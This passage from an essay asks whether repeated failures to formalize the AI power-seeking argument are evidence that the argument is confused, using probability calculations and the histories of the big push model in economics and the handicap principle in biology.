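instead of 0.08. Two independent attempts would both fail with probability 0.36, so the five are worth about two. Using two failures in the original calculation gives 0.14 for an argument that can be formalized now, 0.36 for missing tools and 0.50 for confusion. A sixth attempt by the same method would add almost nothing, because if the first five have failed, the method itself is probably to blame.

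Tarsney's work is more independent, but it still assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, so it shares some of the weakness. We would learn more from a failed attempt that started from what training does and did not count goals than from another variation on the existing theorems.

### Failures nobody hears about

Researchers rarely publish an attempt that produced no theorem, so there have probably been more failures than have been published. If there were one unpublished failure for every published one, the total would be ten instead of five, but the probability of confusion would rise only from 0.58 to 0.62. The increase is small because the hypothesis that further failures count heavily against is already very unlikely.

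Selection among arguments can distort the evidence more. The claim that free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker has a short proof, so nobody includes it in a list of AI risk arguments that people have failed to formalize. Such a list leaves out the successes, so it will contain only failures however good the field's arguments are overall.

The number of attempts is rarely known. One exception came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Only 63% of the 372 were fully solved, so the rate for full solutions was about 6%. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for arguments about AI risk, because there is no list of the attempts and no agreement about which partial results count as successes.

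### The no alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference from failure. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that experiments would confirm the Higgs mechanism, which explains how certain particles get their mass. They had no direct evidence for it, but nobody had found another theory that could account for the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger asked whether a failure to find rivals can support a theory.

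They proved that it can. The failure makes it more likely that few rivals exist, and a theory with few rivals is more likely to be right, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The proof assumes, among other things, that having more rivals never makes it harder to find one, and that the number of rivals is independent of how difficult the problem is. It holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain.

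However, scientists may also have found no rivals because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or several, and is right with probability 0.8 if it has none and 0.2 if it has several. The problem is also equally likely to be easy or hard. If rivals exist, scientists miss them 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the theory is right rises from 0.50 to 0.59, but the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.61. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can be stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is right, and that this weakens the argument.

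The same doubt applies to a search for theorems. Finding none supports both the view that none exist and the view that current mathematics cannot find them. This is why the odds of confusion against missing tools hardly changed in the original calculation.

Tushar Menon objected that the no alternatives argument gives significant support only if one starts with implausible assumptions about how many rivals there are. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary assumptions are plausible in a successful research field, because a theory probably has few unknown rivals if similar theories in the field have repeatedly made correct predictions. Dawid and colleagues had earlier suggested using such a record to set the starting probabilities, but had noted that philosophical theories have no record of empirical tests.

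Arguments about superhuman AI are in much the same position. The closest substitute is the record of informal arguments in other fields, some of which were later formalized in a good theorem while others turned out to be wrong. That record would help set the starting probabilities only if it included the arguments that people gave up on and forgot.

### What remains without the argument

Suppose a student argues that 17 is prime because all odd numbers are prime. The argument fails because 9 is odd but not prime, yet 17 is still prime. Anyone who believed 17 was prime only because of the student's argument should go back to whatever they thought before, but they have no new reason to think 17 is not prime.

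The same goes for probabilities. Suppose that, leaving the power-seeking argument aside, someone puts the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity at 5%. If the argument is sound, they would put it at 50%. They start out 60% confident that it is sound, so their overall estimate is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%

Five failed attempts to formalize the argument reduce their confidence in it to 42% and their overall estimate to about 24%. If someone then shows conclusively that the argument is confused, the estimate falls to 5%. They would need evidence about AI systems to lower it much further, such as a finding that training reliably produces systems that accept being shut down.

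The 5% has to be independent of the argument, which is hard to ensure. A person might base it on a survey of AI researchers, some of whom gave high figures because the power-seeking argument had persuaded them. If the argument becomes less credible, those answers should count for less too.

A long and fruitless search can also push the estimate slightly below its starting point, because people might have found a good argument by now if the danger were real. Suppose they had a 20% chance of finding one if the danger is real and no chance if it isn't. Their failure then lowers an estimate of 5% to about 4%. The reduction would be larger if a real danger would almost certainly have led to a good argument, but Carlsmith's conclusion is about systems that nobody has built, and there is little reason to expect a convincing argument about them to be easy to find.

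### Cheap proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Other results have followed. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, on the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about which quantities are hard to compute using only addition and multiplication.

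Translating existing proofs into code has also become much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000.

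None of this changes how much the older failures count as evidence, because those attempts' chances of success depended on the people and tools of the time. But if proofs are now easy to produce, a new failure could count for more, by an amount that depends on what the earlier attempts lacked.

The local smoothing conjecture had an exact statement for 35 years before anyone proved it in full. The power-seeking argument has no agreed statement to prove, so someone first has to decide what "power" means, which goals training is likely to produce, and how closely a model has to match a real system. The people who run Lean's public benchmark for AI provers ask for problems that can be stated mostly with existing definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup, and few arguments about AI risk would qualify.

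Even in ordinary mathematics, a computer can check only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to check that the statement is the one people cared about, and Leech and colleagues wrote four days after OpenAI's October release that nobody had yet done this for its Lean proofs. For a famous conjecture, a person can do this by comparing the code with an accepted definition, but "power" has no accepted definition.

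AI can still help people look for definitions. In November, OpenAI's *Science* page featured a candidate definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, and credited GPT-6 Astra with helping to turn the idea into a detailed proof. After OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for much of her career, she wrote that mathematics might become heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI can help check and carry out. Aaronson quotes her message in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

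Someone with a new definition of power could ask an AI system to look for cases where the definition gives an absurd answer, like Turner's example of the student choosing between college and trade school. The system might find many in an afternoon, though people would still have to judge which answers are absurd.

Researchers can already use these tools on parts of alignment theory. Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* outlines a graduate course that includes the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine should let a person switch it off. Researchers can state and prove results about that model without first settling what power is.

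How much further failures should raise the probability of confusion depends on whether AI provers could supply whatever is missing. Suppose that three new attempts with AI provers fail after the original five, and that each had an 80% chance of success if existing mathematics was good enough. If the provers could also develop missing mathematics, giving each attempt a 30% chance where tools were lacking, the probability of confusion rises from 0.58 to 0.81. If what is missing is a theory of training that no prover can supply, the chance where tools were lacking stays at 2%, and the probability rises only to 0.61.

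These figures again assume independent attempts. If ten thousand AI agents all worked from the same bad definition of power, their work would be closer to a single attempt, and their failure would mostly be evidence against the definition.

Some successes are also less impressive when proofs are easy to produce. An AI system that can choose its own definitions and assumptions could produce hundreds of theorems about power-seeking, including ones that are true by definition or that fit no real system. A theorem is better evidence that the concept is clear if people fixed the definitions before the search for a proof began, and chose them for reasons other than making the proof easier.

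## Economics: the big push, modelled after 46 years

The big push argument, about why poor countries stay poor, persuaded many economists in the 1940s and 1950s but seemed meaningless to them by the 1970s. Three economists published a formal version in 1989, decades after the argument was first made. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, Krugman blames the delay on the tools economists had for building models. He thinks rising standards of rigour made them lose sight of a good idea for a generation. Others who know the period disagree about the cause.

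### The shoe factory

During the Second World War the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan was secretary of a group at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, that studied how to rebuild Europe. According to Alacevich's (2019) archival study of his career, British observers thought a developed Eastern Europe would help contain Germany. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), Rosenstein-Rodan estimated that about a quarter of the region's 100 to 110 million people had little or no work. He wanted to know why private investors would not build the industries to employ them.

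He imagined an investor who moves 20,000 of these people from the land to a large shoe factory, at much higher pay. If they spent all their wages on shoes, the factory would have most of the customers it needed. But they will spend most of their pay on other things, so the factory cannot sell its output and the investor stays away. Suppose instead that a million people go to work at the same time in many industries that together make most of what workers buy. The shoemakers buy bread and cloth, and the bakers and weavers buy shoes. Every industry may then cover its costs, though none would have done so alone.

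Rosenstein-Rodan counted this among the "external economies" of an investment, meaning benefits that go to someone other than the investor. Training is another example, since a firm that teaches a peasant a trade may lose the money it spent when the worker leaves for a competitor. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore proposed planning the region's new industry as if it were one firm, so that a benefit one factory gave another would show up in the firm's own profits. Economists came to call this kind of coordinated investment a big push.

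### Why economists lost interest

The investor could build a smaller shoe factory to suit the existing market, but each pair would cost more to make. The argument therefore needs economies of scale, which economists of the time had trouble modelling.

Economists could model perfect competition, in which every firm is too small to affect the price. But if larger firms have lower costs, they tend to drive out smaller ones until only a few are left. Economists had a theory of monopoly, but no general theory of how a few large rivals set their prices, let alone of an economy full of them. Krugman thinks a paper like Rosenstein-Rodan's would have been unpublishable after 1970, if not earlier. Referees would have asked about the smaller factory, and if the answer was economies of scale, they would have objected that nobody knew how to model the resulting market.

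Some economists tried to model the big push, and Krugman thinks Marcus Fleming came painfully close in the mid-1950s. Albert Hirschman instead rejected the pressure for mathematical consistency in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958) and recommended a pragmatic approach. Krugman admires the book but thinks it led its followers into a dead end. Arthur Lewis's theory of surplus farm labour, which left out economies of scale, inspired a huge literature because, Krugman argues, economists could model it with the tools they had.

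He compares this with the history of European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century maps filled the interior with second-hand reports, including the River Niger and Timbuktu but also people with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers accepted only what reliable travellers had measured with instruments. Their coastlines were excellent, but they left the interior blank, omitting real rivers as well as imaginary people, until explorers filled it in again in the 19th century.

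A blank on one of those maps was no evidence for or against a river being there. But the old maps also included monsters, and someone who kept using them could not have told from the maps alone which entries were real. The comparison explains how a discipline can lose a true idea, but gives no reason to think that any particular lost idea is true.

### A model with numbers

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, presented three ways that industries that would each lose money alone could all profit together. Krugman's essay contains a simpler version of their work that needs only a little algebra.

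Suppose an economy makes many goods, has 100 workers for each good, and divides its spending equally among the goods. A worker using traditional methods earns 1 by making 1 unit, which sells for 1. A modern factory needs 30 workers before it can make anything, then half a worker for each unit. It must pay w times the traditional wage to attract workers. Only one entrepreneur per good can use the modern method. She cannot charge more than 1, because traditional producers would undercut her. She gains nothing by charging less, because customers spend a fixed amount on her good whatever the price.

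If she modernizes alone, she sells the same 100 units as the traditional producers did. She needs 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 workers and pays them 80w, so she makes a profit only if w is below 100/80 = 1.25.

If every industry modernizes, each has 100 workers, who make (100 − 30)/0.5 = 140 units. Wages and profits together also rise to 140 per good, so people can buy all the output. Each factory pays 100w in wages and makes a profit if w is below 1.4.

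| Modern wage (traditional = 1) | Profit of a lone modern factory | Profit of each factory if all modernize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 20 | The economy always modernizes |
| 1.3 | −4 | 10 | It can stay traditional or stay modern |
| 1.5 | −20 | −10 | It never modernizes |

At a wage of 1.3 both outcomes are stable, because no firm wants to be the first to modernize and none wants to go back once all have modernized. The same assumptions determine how big the push must be. If a quarter of the industries are modern, each modern factory sells about 106 units and loses about 2. If half are modern, each sells about 113 and makes a small profit. The break-even point is about 44% of industries, above which the rest will modernize without help.

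The trap disappears if either of two assumptions is dropped. Without the 30 fixed workers, a modern factory makes a profit at any wage below 2, whether or not the others modernize, so there is nothing to coordinate. If modern factories could hire at the traditional wage, a lone factory would take in 100, pay out 80 and have no reason to wait. Krugman recalls that economists used to call the big push nonsensical, because rational firms would adopt a better technology. They were right about an economy without fixed costs or without a wage premium, but missed that an economy with both can be trapped. Non-economists tended to make the opposite mistake and assume that a trap must involve culture, ignorance or short-sighted investors, none of which appears in the model.

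### An obstacle that economists went around

Krugman says the theory was held up by the difficulty of combining economies of scale with a model of competition. Some defenders of the power-seeking argument also blame missing mathematics, though few are as specific. Economists worked around this obstacle rather than removing it. When Krugman wrote, there was still no general theory of how a few large rivals set prices. The model avoids the need for one by giving each good a single modern producer, whose price is set by traditional competitors.

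Specialists in industrial organization (the study of firms and markets) developed such tricks in the 1970s. Krugman still wonders whether the delay was necessary, because the model takes only three pages, two equations and one diagram, and it seems to him that someone could have written it in 1955. But the economists who liked simple models were working on perfect competition, and those who cared about development had lost patience with models that looked silly.

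If that is right, the 46 years contain little repeated failure. Krugman's history describes one attempt that nearly succeeded and a long period in which hardly anybody tried. An economist in 1975 who took the lack of a model as strong evidence of confusion would have been wrong, partly because so few people had tried to build one.

### What might be true

The model also weakened the claim. The big push had sounded like something that must be true of poor countries, but in the model it is true only for some values, such as a modern wage between 1.25 and 1.4 in the example. Rosenstein-Rodan's article does not suggest that the conclusion depends on such a range. Krugman says that a model like this makes one want to start measuring, whereas the verbal version gives a false sense of understanding.

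This is one reason he still defends the demand for models after describing what was lost because of it. He also thinks there is no real alternative, because people who say they can do without models use metaphors instead, and a metaphor is a simplified model that its user has not examined. As an example of what a simple model can show, he describes an experiment by the meteorologist Dave Fultz, who put water in a dishpan on a slowly rotating turntable and heated the rim. The pan had no oceans, mountains or seasons, but the water formed eddies like storms and a narrow, fast stream like the jet stream. The experiment showed that a temperature difference and rotation were enough to produce the basic pattern of the weather.

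Krugman admits that the narrowing of attention has drawbacks in physical science too. People had long believed that certain clouds meant a storm was coming. Meteorologists mostly ignored the look of the sky while they studied wind and pressure, until a group of Norwegian scientists found in 1919 that clouds were a good guide to how storms develop. Krugman advises economists to watch for neglected ideas of this kind, then says that he cannot think of any. There may be few left, or economists trained on models may be poor at spotting them. He also picked his examples with hindsight, as Muehlhauser did with causation.

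### Was the missing model to blame?

Krugman says that the crisis in development theory was neither empirical nor ideological, but the economist Joseph Stiglitz thinks ideology had a lot to do with it. In *Comment on "Toward a Counter-Counterrevolution in Development Theory," by Krugman* (1993), a reply to an earlier version of Krugman's history, he argues that the ideas never died and only seemed to have done so at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Krugman had been a student. Economists at Cambridge and Stanford kept working on economies of scale and imperfect competition, and several published formal models of growth in the 1960s. Stiglitz finds it more plausible that free-market ideas had come to dominate American intellectual life, which reduced the demand for theories that called for planning.

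He adds that being able to write down a model of something "proves almost nothing" about whether it is true or important. At most it tests whether the ideas are consistent. Krugman describes his own method in similar terms. In a passage quoted in *In Honor of Paul Krugman*, he says the essential purpose of such analysis is to build intuition, and that its main contribution is often a language for discussing the problem.

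Stiglitz also says that he and his colleagues were dissatisfied with their models in the 1960s because the results depended too much on special assumptions. He suggests that later progress may have come partly from a willingness to accept such assumptions. The example above has several, including a single modern producer for each good and spending that never shifts between goods. Whether an argument counts as formalized may therefore depend on how much artificiality a profession tolerates at the time, rather than on a fixed standard.

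The historian Michele Alacevich gives more weight to events. *Theory and Practice in Development Economics* (Alacevich 2017) describes how many ambitious national plans had disappointing results by the 1960s, and how trade studies found that protecting local industry from imports had become harmful. Development economics also changed while economics as a whole was moving towards formal theory. On this account, the missing model was at most part of the problem. Hirschman blamed attacks by both free-market and Marxist economists, and the civil wars and dictatorships that discredited the hope that growth would bring political progress.

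Hirschman also had a better reason for avoiding formal models than impatience with mathematics. In the 1960s he visited World Bank projects and concluded that each was a unique combination of its own features and its social and political surroundings. A three-page model with two equations cannot capture that kind of knowledge. But the Bank's economists found nothing in his book that helped them evaluate the next project, so they turned to formal cost-benefit analysis. This fits Krugman's claim that ideas soon lose their influence unless someone puts them in a form that others can reuse.

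Formal methods did not solve the Bank's problem either. As Alacevich recounts, a panel led by the economist Angus Deaton reviewed the Bank's research in 2006 and found that pressure to publish in academic journals led researchers to neglect important policy questions.

These objections make the big push a weaker example of an idea neglected for lack of tools, since economists may have had other reasons to drop it. But the 1989 model still showed that the argument had been consistent all along, even when economists could not see what it meant.

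### Big pushes in practice

The argument can be consistent without being true of any actual country, and Stiglitz doubts that it applies to countries that trade. In the example with a wage of 1.3, a lone factory loses money because it can sell only 100 units. If it could sell another 40 abroad at the same price, it would take in 140, pay 130 in wages, and make a profit even if no other factory opened. Stiglitz allows that a subtler version might work for things a country cannot easily import or export. Electricity and local transport are plausible cases.

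Still, the model indicates what to look for. At a wage of 1.3, a subsidy slightly above 4 per factory would persuade firms to modernize, and the government could withdraw it once half the industries had done so. At 1.5, the factories would close when the subsidy ended, and at 1.2 they would have opened without it. So if an economy is in a trap, a temporary push should have lasting effects, though lasting effects alone do not prove that there was a trap.

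Southern Italy got one of the largest programmes of this kind. Rosenstein-Rodan, by then at the World Bank, was central to negotiating its first loan to Italy, in 1951, and later directed research on the country. Despite heavy spending, industry in the South never began to grow on its own. "The dynamo may be there, but the transmission belt does not work," he wrote in 1963 (quoted in Alacevich). One possible reason is that southern workers could spend their new wages on goods from the industrial North, so their demand did not support southern factories.

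Later research is less negative about parts of the programme. *State intervention and economic growth in Southern Italy* finds that the agency in charge was effective for two decades, while its technical staff had substantial autonomy, but then became a source of waste. Buscemi (2025), in *No revenge of the places that don't matter?*, estimates that handing development policy to local institutions in 1971 reduced the South's GDP per person by 11% over the following decade. Incoronato and Lattanzio (2025), in *Place-based industrial policies and local agglomeration in the long run*, studied industrial clusters that the government supported in the 1960s and 1970s. Firms and workers remained concentrated there long after the support ended, and local wages stayed higher, but the effects depended on what each place had been like beforehand. Bad administration can therefore explain some of the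 disappointing results, so the Italian case is a poor test of the theory.

South Korea's record is better. Between 1973 and 1979 its government promoted heavy industry and chemicals. The economist Nathan Lane found that the targeted industries grew significantly more than others and kept their gains after the policy was cut back, according to an abstract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, found that subsidized firms were still larger than unsubsidized ones 30 years later. A successful big push would produce both results, but subsidized firms might also stay ahead because they had gained experience or bought better machines.

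Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, tested the mechanism more directly, using South Korean subsidies for foreign technology in the 1970s. Firms were more likely to adopt the technology if other local firms already had, and adoption benefited neighbouring firms. This is evidence that firms' decisions depended on one another, as the theory requires. But the benefits need not have come from workers' spending, so the evidence supports the general idea of a coordination problem more than the story about shoes. In their model, whether the economy has more than one stable outcome depends on values they estimate from the data.

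The record is worse elsewhere. In VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions*, Lane writes that many researchers see industrial policy in Latin America and Africa as lacklustre, often because politically connected groups captured the benefits. Lane also writes that economists have reached no consensus on whether such policies work.

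## Biology: the handicap principle, rejected, accepted and disputed again

The 1989 model of the big push showed economists what a half-forgotten argument had meant. The handicap principle in biology has a more confusing history. It is meant to explain why animals can trust each other's signals. Most biologists rejected it in the 1970s, when models failed to support it, and accepted it in the 1990s because of a model that seemed to prove it. Critics now argue that this model proved a different idea.

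### The tail as a test

Darwin thought that peacocks evolved long, bright tails because peahens prefer males that have them, but he could not explain the preference. In 1930 Ronald Fisher suggested that such a preference can reinforce itself, because once many females like long tails, a female who mates with a long-tailed male tends to have attractive sons.

In *Mate Selection* (1975), the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that females benefit from choosing males with long tails. On his account, a long tail shows a male's quality because it endangers him. Predators can see him more easily and he finds it harder to escape, so a male who has survived with a long tail has passed a test. Zahavi called the tail a handicap, and claimed that sexual selection works only by favouring traits that lower survival. He granted that a female would do better with an equally good male without the long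 tail, if she could recognize one.

Zahavi extended the idea to warblers that sing in the open and to seabirds that fight over nest sites in the middle of a colony. He offered these as interpretations of the facts, not as proof. Apart from one sketched graph, the argument was entirely verbal.

### Models that failed

If a female picks a long-tailed male, her sons inherit his long tail, along with whatever genes helped him survive despite it. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith doubted that anyone could work out in words whether she gains or loses overall, so in *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle* (1976) he simulated a population with three genes. One makes animals of both sexes more likely to survive. Another gives males a long tail, whether they are strong or weak. The third makes females mate only with long-tailed males.

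Suppose that half of males are strong, whether or not they have the long tail, and that without it strong males survive at a rate of 1 and weak ones at 0.5. If the tail cuts both rates by 20%, to 0.8 and 0.4, 67% of the survivors are strong with or without the tail, so a female learns nothing about a male's strength from his tail. If the tail cuts the weak males' rate by 40% instead, to 0.3, 73% of the long-tailed survivors are strong, compared with 67% of the others. A female who chooses a long-tailed male is then slightly more likely to get a strong mate, but her sons inherit a tail that makes them more likely to die.

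Maynard Smith started with one choosy female in a thousand, to keep Fisher's process out of the simulation. For every combination of values he tried, both the tail and the preference for it became rarer. When he started with a fifth of the females choosy, both could spread if the tail was not too dangerous, but Fisher's process caused this, and it works best when the tail is no handicap at all. Zahavi's mechanism succeeded only when sons did not inherit the tail and the tail harmed weak males more than strong ones. Maynard Smith thought the genetics this required were special pleading, but he wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that the handicap principle could not operate, because different assumptions might make it work.

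*The Handicap Principle*, a critical history by Penn and Számadó (2019), describes two more models from the same years. In one, by Davis and O'Donald, choosy females lost out because their offspring carried the costly trait. The other, by Bell, also did not support Zahavi's mechanism. Biologists generally concluded that the principle's logic was flawed. Richard Dawkins joked in *The Selfish Gene* that by this reasoning males should evolve to have only one leg and one eye.

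In *The Cost of Honesty* (1977), a note of about two pages, Zahavi replied that the models were too simple. Young or weak deer grow smaller antlers than healthy adults, and birds' breeding plumage also varies with their condition. If each male grows a display that suits his condition, and a display of a given size is less of a burden to a strong male than to a weak one, then signals can stay honest at "a very small cost". Zahavi identified a specific wrong assumption in the models, but he did not build a better model.

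The results remained mixed through the 1980s. Mark Kirkpatrick tried several genetic models, including some in which the display depended on the male's condition, and concluded that the mechanism did not work. In "Sexual Selection: The Handicap Principle Does Work -- Sometimes" (1987), Pomiankowski showed that under certain conditions the principle could exaggerate both the handicap and the preference for it, but could not by itself start the preference while the handicap was rare.

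### Grafen's proof

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned from genetics to game theory. Females cannot see a male's quality q, but they can see his level of advertising a and use it to form an estimate p of his quality. His fitness depends on q, a and p. More advertising lowers it, and a higher estimate raises it. The crucial assumption is that extra advertising lowers a better male's fitness less, relative to how much a higher estimate raises it.

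In Grafen's model, males follow a rule for how much to advertise, and females follow a rule for interpreting the advertising. The two rules are evolutionarily stable if no male or female could do better by departing from them. Grafen proved that a stable pair of rules exists in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. He also proved that in any stable pair where better males advertise more and males benefit from higher estimates, advertising must be honest. It must also reduce males' fitness, apart from its effect on females' estimates, and reduce it more for worse males. He wrote that Zahavi's major claims "are thus vindicated".

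In one of Grafen's examples, a male survives with probability qᵃ, where a is at least 1, and the number of mates he attracts is proportional to a power of p. Take that power to be 3 and let the worst males have a quality of 0.2. The equilibrium is then as follows:

| Quality (chance of survival with minimal advertising) | Advertising level | Actual chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
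| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 |

The best males give up most of their chance of survival to advertise, yet they still survive slightly more often than the worst males, who give up none of it. Grafen therefore warned biologists not to expect animals with bigger displays to die younger, even if displaying lowers each animal's chance of survival.

Grafen's paper changed many minds. Khan (2008), in *Math convinces Dawkins*, quotes Dawkins as recalling that Maynard Smith had left room for someone to find a better model, and that Grafen did. "I was wrong to dismiss Zahavi, and so were a lot of other people," Dawkins adds. Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society.

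In a Web of Stories interview with Dawkins, recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith said that his own model had failed because it handicapped strong and weak males equally. He misremembered, as his 1976 simulation had let the tail handicap weak males more. The actual difference from Grafen's model lay elsewhere, including in how males came to advertise. Genes fixed whether a male in Maynard Smith's model had a tail, whereas Grafen's males could adjust their advertising to their quality.

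Grafen published a second paper with a genetic model, but in it a male's quality came from his environment, and a female who chose well simply had more offspring. As Penn and Számadó point out, this left Maynard Smith's original objection unanswered, because neither of Grafen's models showed that a father's good genes make up for the handicap his sons inherit. Grafen did try a version of the first model in which males' advertising lowers females' fitness, and found that honest signalling survived at a lower level. But Nöldeke and Samuelson later built a fuller game in which it survived only if the advertising did not lower females' fitness.

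### Who has to pay

Suppose a display brings any male extra matings worth 10 units of fitness, but also reduces a weak male's fitness by 12 units and a strong male's by 4. A strong male gains 6 units overall by displaying and a weak one would lose 2, so only strong males display, and females do well to prefer males that display. The table varies the two reductions and keeps the benefit at 10.

| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Who gains by displaying | Does the display identify strong males? |
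|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Strong males only | Yes |
| 0 | 12 | Strong males only | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | Both | No |
| 8 | 8 | Both | No |

The display remains honest even when strong males lose nothing by displaying, because a weak male who copied them would still lose more than he gained. It becomes useless when the weak male's loss from displaying falls to 8, even if the strong male's stays at 4. Honesty therefore depends on how much a weak male would lose by cheating, and no male suffers that loss while the display is honest. The display can also be honest when all males lose the same amount. If each loses 8 by displaying, but the extra matings are worth 10 to a strong male and 5 to a weak one, only strong males display. Biologists have used a similar model to explain why parents can trust their chicks' begging, since food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one.

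Penn and Számadó build their case on this distinction, and attribute two hypotheses to Zahavi. The first, from 1975, is that signals are honest because they reduce survival. Zahavi later emphasized waste, and proposed that signals evolve by a special kind of selection that favours it. The second, from 1977, is that males invest in a display according to their condition, because exaggeration would harm a weak male more than it helped him. This second hypothesis does not require waste, and Penn and Számadó conclude that it is the one Grafen's model supports.

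Grafen himself described his result in terms of the first hypothesis. He wrote that stable signalling requires honesty, "which necessitates waste", and that selection favours the signal because it reduces its bearer's fitness. In the next sentence he corrected this, saying that the signal reduces one part of fitness and more than makes up for the loss in another. The signal is then not a waste overall, just as a shop has not wasted £4 on advertising if the advertising brings in an extra £10.

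The equations also do not quite establish that honest signals are costly overall. They show that making his display slightly bigger would cost a male as much as he gained from it. To conclude that his whole display has a positive cost, Grafen had to assume separately that the worst males' displays cost nothing, which may be realistic.

In 1985, Magnus Enquist had already described a model in which honest signals cost nothing to send. Two animals, each either weak or strong, are in a contest. Strong animals give one signal and weak animals give another. A weak animal could give the strong signal, but it would then risk a fight with a strong opponent. Grafen nevertheless counted the model's signals as costly, because of what an opponent would do to an animal that bluffed.

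So "cost" sometimes meant the cost to honest animals and sometimes the cost that cheats would face. Under the first meaning, a costly signal uses up resources, but the cost does not keep it honest. Under the second, the cost keeps the signal honest without anyone having to waste anything. Neither meaning supports all of Zahavi's claim that waste guarantees honesty, so the concept is confused in the strict sense.

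### What the defenders keep

Penn and Számadó separate the two hypotheses more sharply than Zahavi did, and readers could find either one in his work. Zahavi had already written in 1975 that better birds can take larger risks, and he presented his 1977 note as further remarks on the same principle. He later defined a reliable signal as one that burdens a cheater more than an honest animal. Yet in a 1997 book he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "waste can make sense", and that the waste itself makes an advertisement reliable.

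Grafen listed four readings of the handicap principle and thought his own was what Zahavi mainly had in mind. When some readers of a draft told him the connection looked remote, he replied with a short argument in words. Females would stop responding to a signal that misled them, so a stable signal must be honest on average. If males would otherwise gain by exaggerating, something must make exaggeration costly. The argument is convincing but concerns only the cost of exaggeration.

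Some later defenders accept this and keep the name. In 2014 Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry wrote that the fundamental point of costly signalling theory is the potential cost of faking a signal, and that the theory also covers honest signals that cost very little. A 2025 paper by Falk and colleagues uses "handicap mechanisms" for any difference in costs or benefits that keeps signals honest. By these definitions, the free display in the table's second row is still a handicap, although the strong male who gives it suffers no disadvantage. Others have kept the older meaning. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments* (Clifton, Braun and Abrams, 2016) starts from the premise that ornaments must be costly to ensure honesty.

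The dispute matters for more than the name, because biologists have spent decades measuring the energy that honest animals put into their displays, which is the 4 in the example. Honesty depends on the 12, which a researcher can estimate only by finding out what would happen to a weak animal that displayed like a strong one. Penn and Számadó note that few studies have tested Grafen's model, and that many have instead examined whether honest signals are a large burden on the animals that send them.

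Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose replacing handicaps with trade-offs as the explanation for honest signals. An animal faces a trade-off when having more of one thing, such as matings, means having less of another, such as years of life. They predict that signals will be honest where strong and weak animals face different trade-offs, and deceptive where both face the same one. For example, an edible butterfly can copy a poisonous species' wing pattern if the pattern is no harder for it to produce.

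Számadó and other researchers tested the idea in 2022 with people playing a signalling game. The players were honest whenever the trade-off depended on their condition, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable to send. This is good evidence against the claim that signals must be costly to be honest. It is weaker evidence about peacocks, because people in a laboratory game can respond to the payoffs the experimenters set.

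The theory's breadth may also be a weakness. Számadó and colleagues know of no model of honest signalling that lacks such a trade-off. If biologists can always describe a stable honest signal as a trade-off after the fact, the theory comes close to being true by definition. To test it, they need to measure the trade-off first and then predict whether the signal will be honest. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also treats displays as investments. He predicts that honesty can break down only if each further gain in a male's ability to survive brings a larger return than the one before, which could turn out to be false.

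### What philosophers made of it

In 2011 the philosopher Jonathan Grose wrote that biologists' acceptance of the principle "appears to have been driven by the history of its mathematical modelling", and suggested that they had given models too much weight compared with observations. Penn and Számadó answer that biologists also ignored models whose results they did not expect, including several showing that signals could be honest without being a handicap. They add that endorsements by Dawkins and Maynard Smith probably started a bandwagon. Both points seem right, since biologists could have checked what Grafen's equations implied without collecting new data.

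*The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact* (2015) questions a distinction behind the whole debate, which biologists usually draw between signals an animal could fake at a cost and signals it cannot fake at all. For example, the anatomy of a small red deer stag's throat may prevent him from roaring like a big one, or he may be able to do so but exhaust himself. The paper argues that this distinction is an artifact of the popular models, and that cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important. In the numerical example, raising a weak male's cost from 12 to 1,000 turns a display he could fake at a loss into one he effectively cannot fake. Grafen had conceded that there was a grey area between the two kinds of signal.

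### Reading the failures and the success

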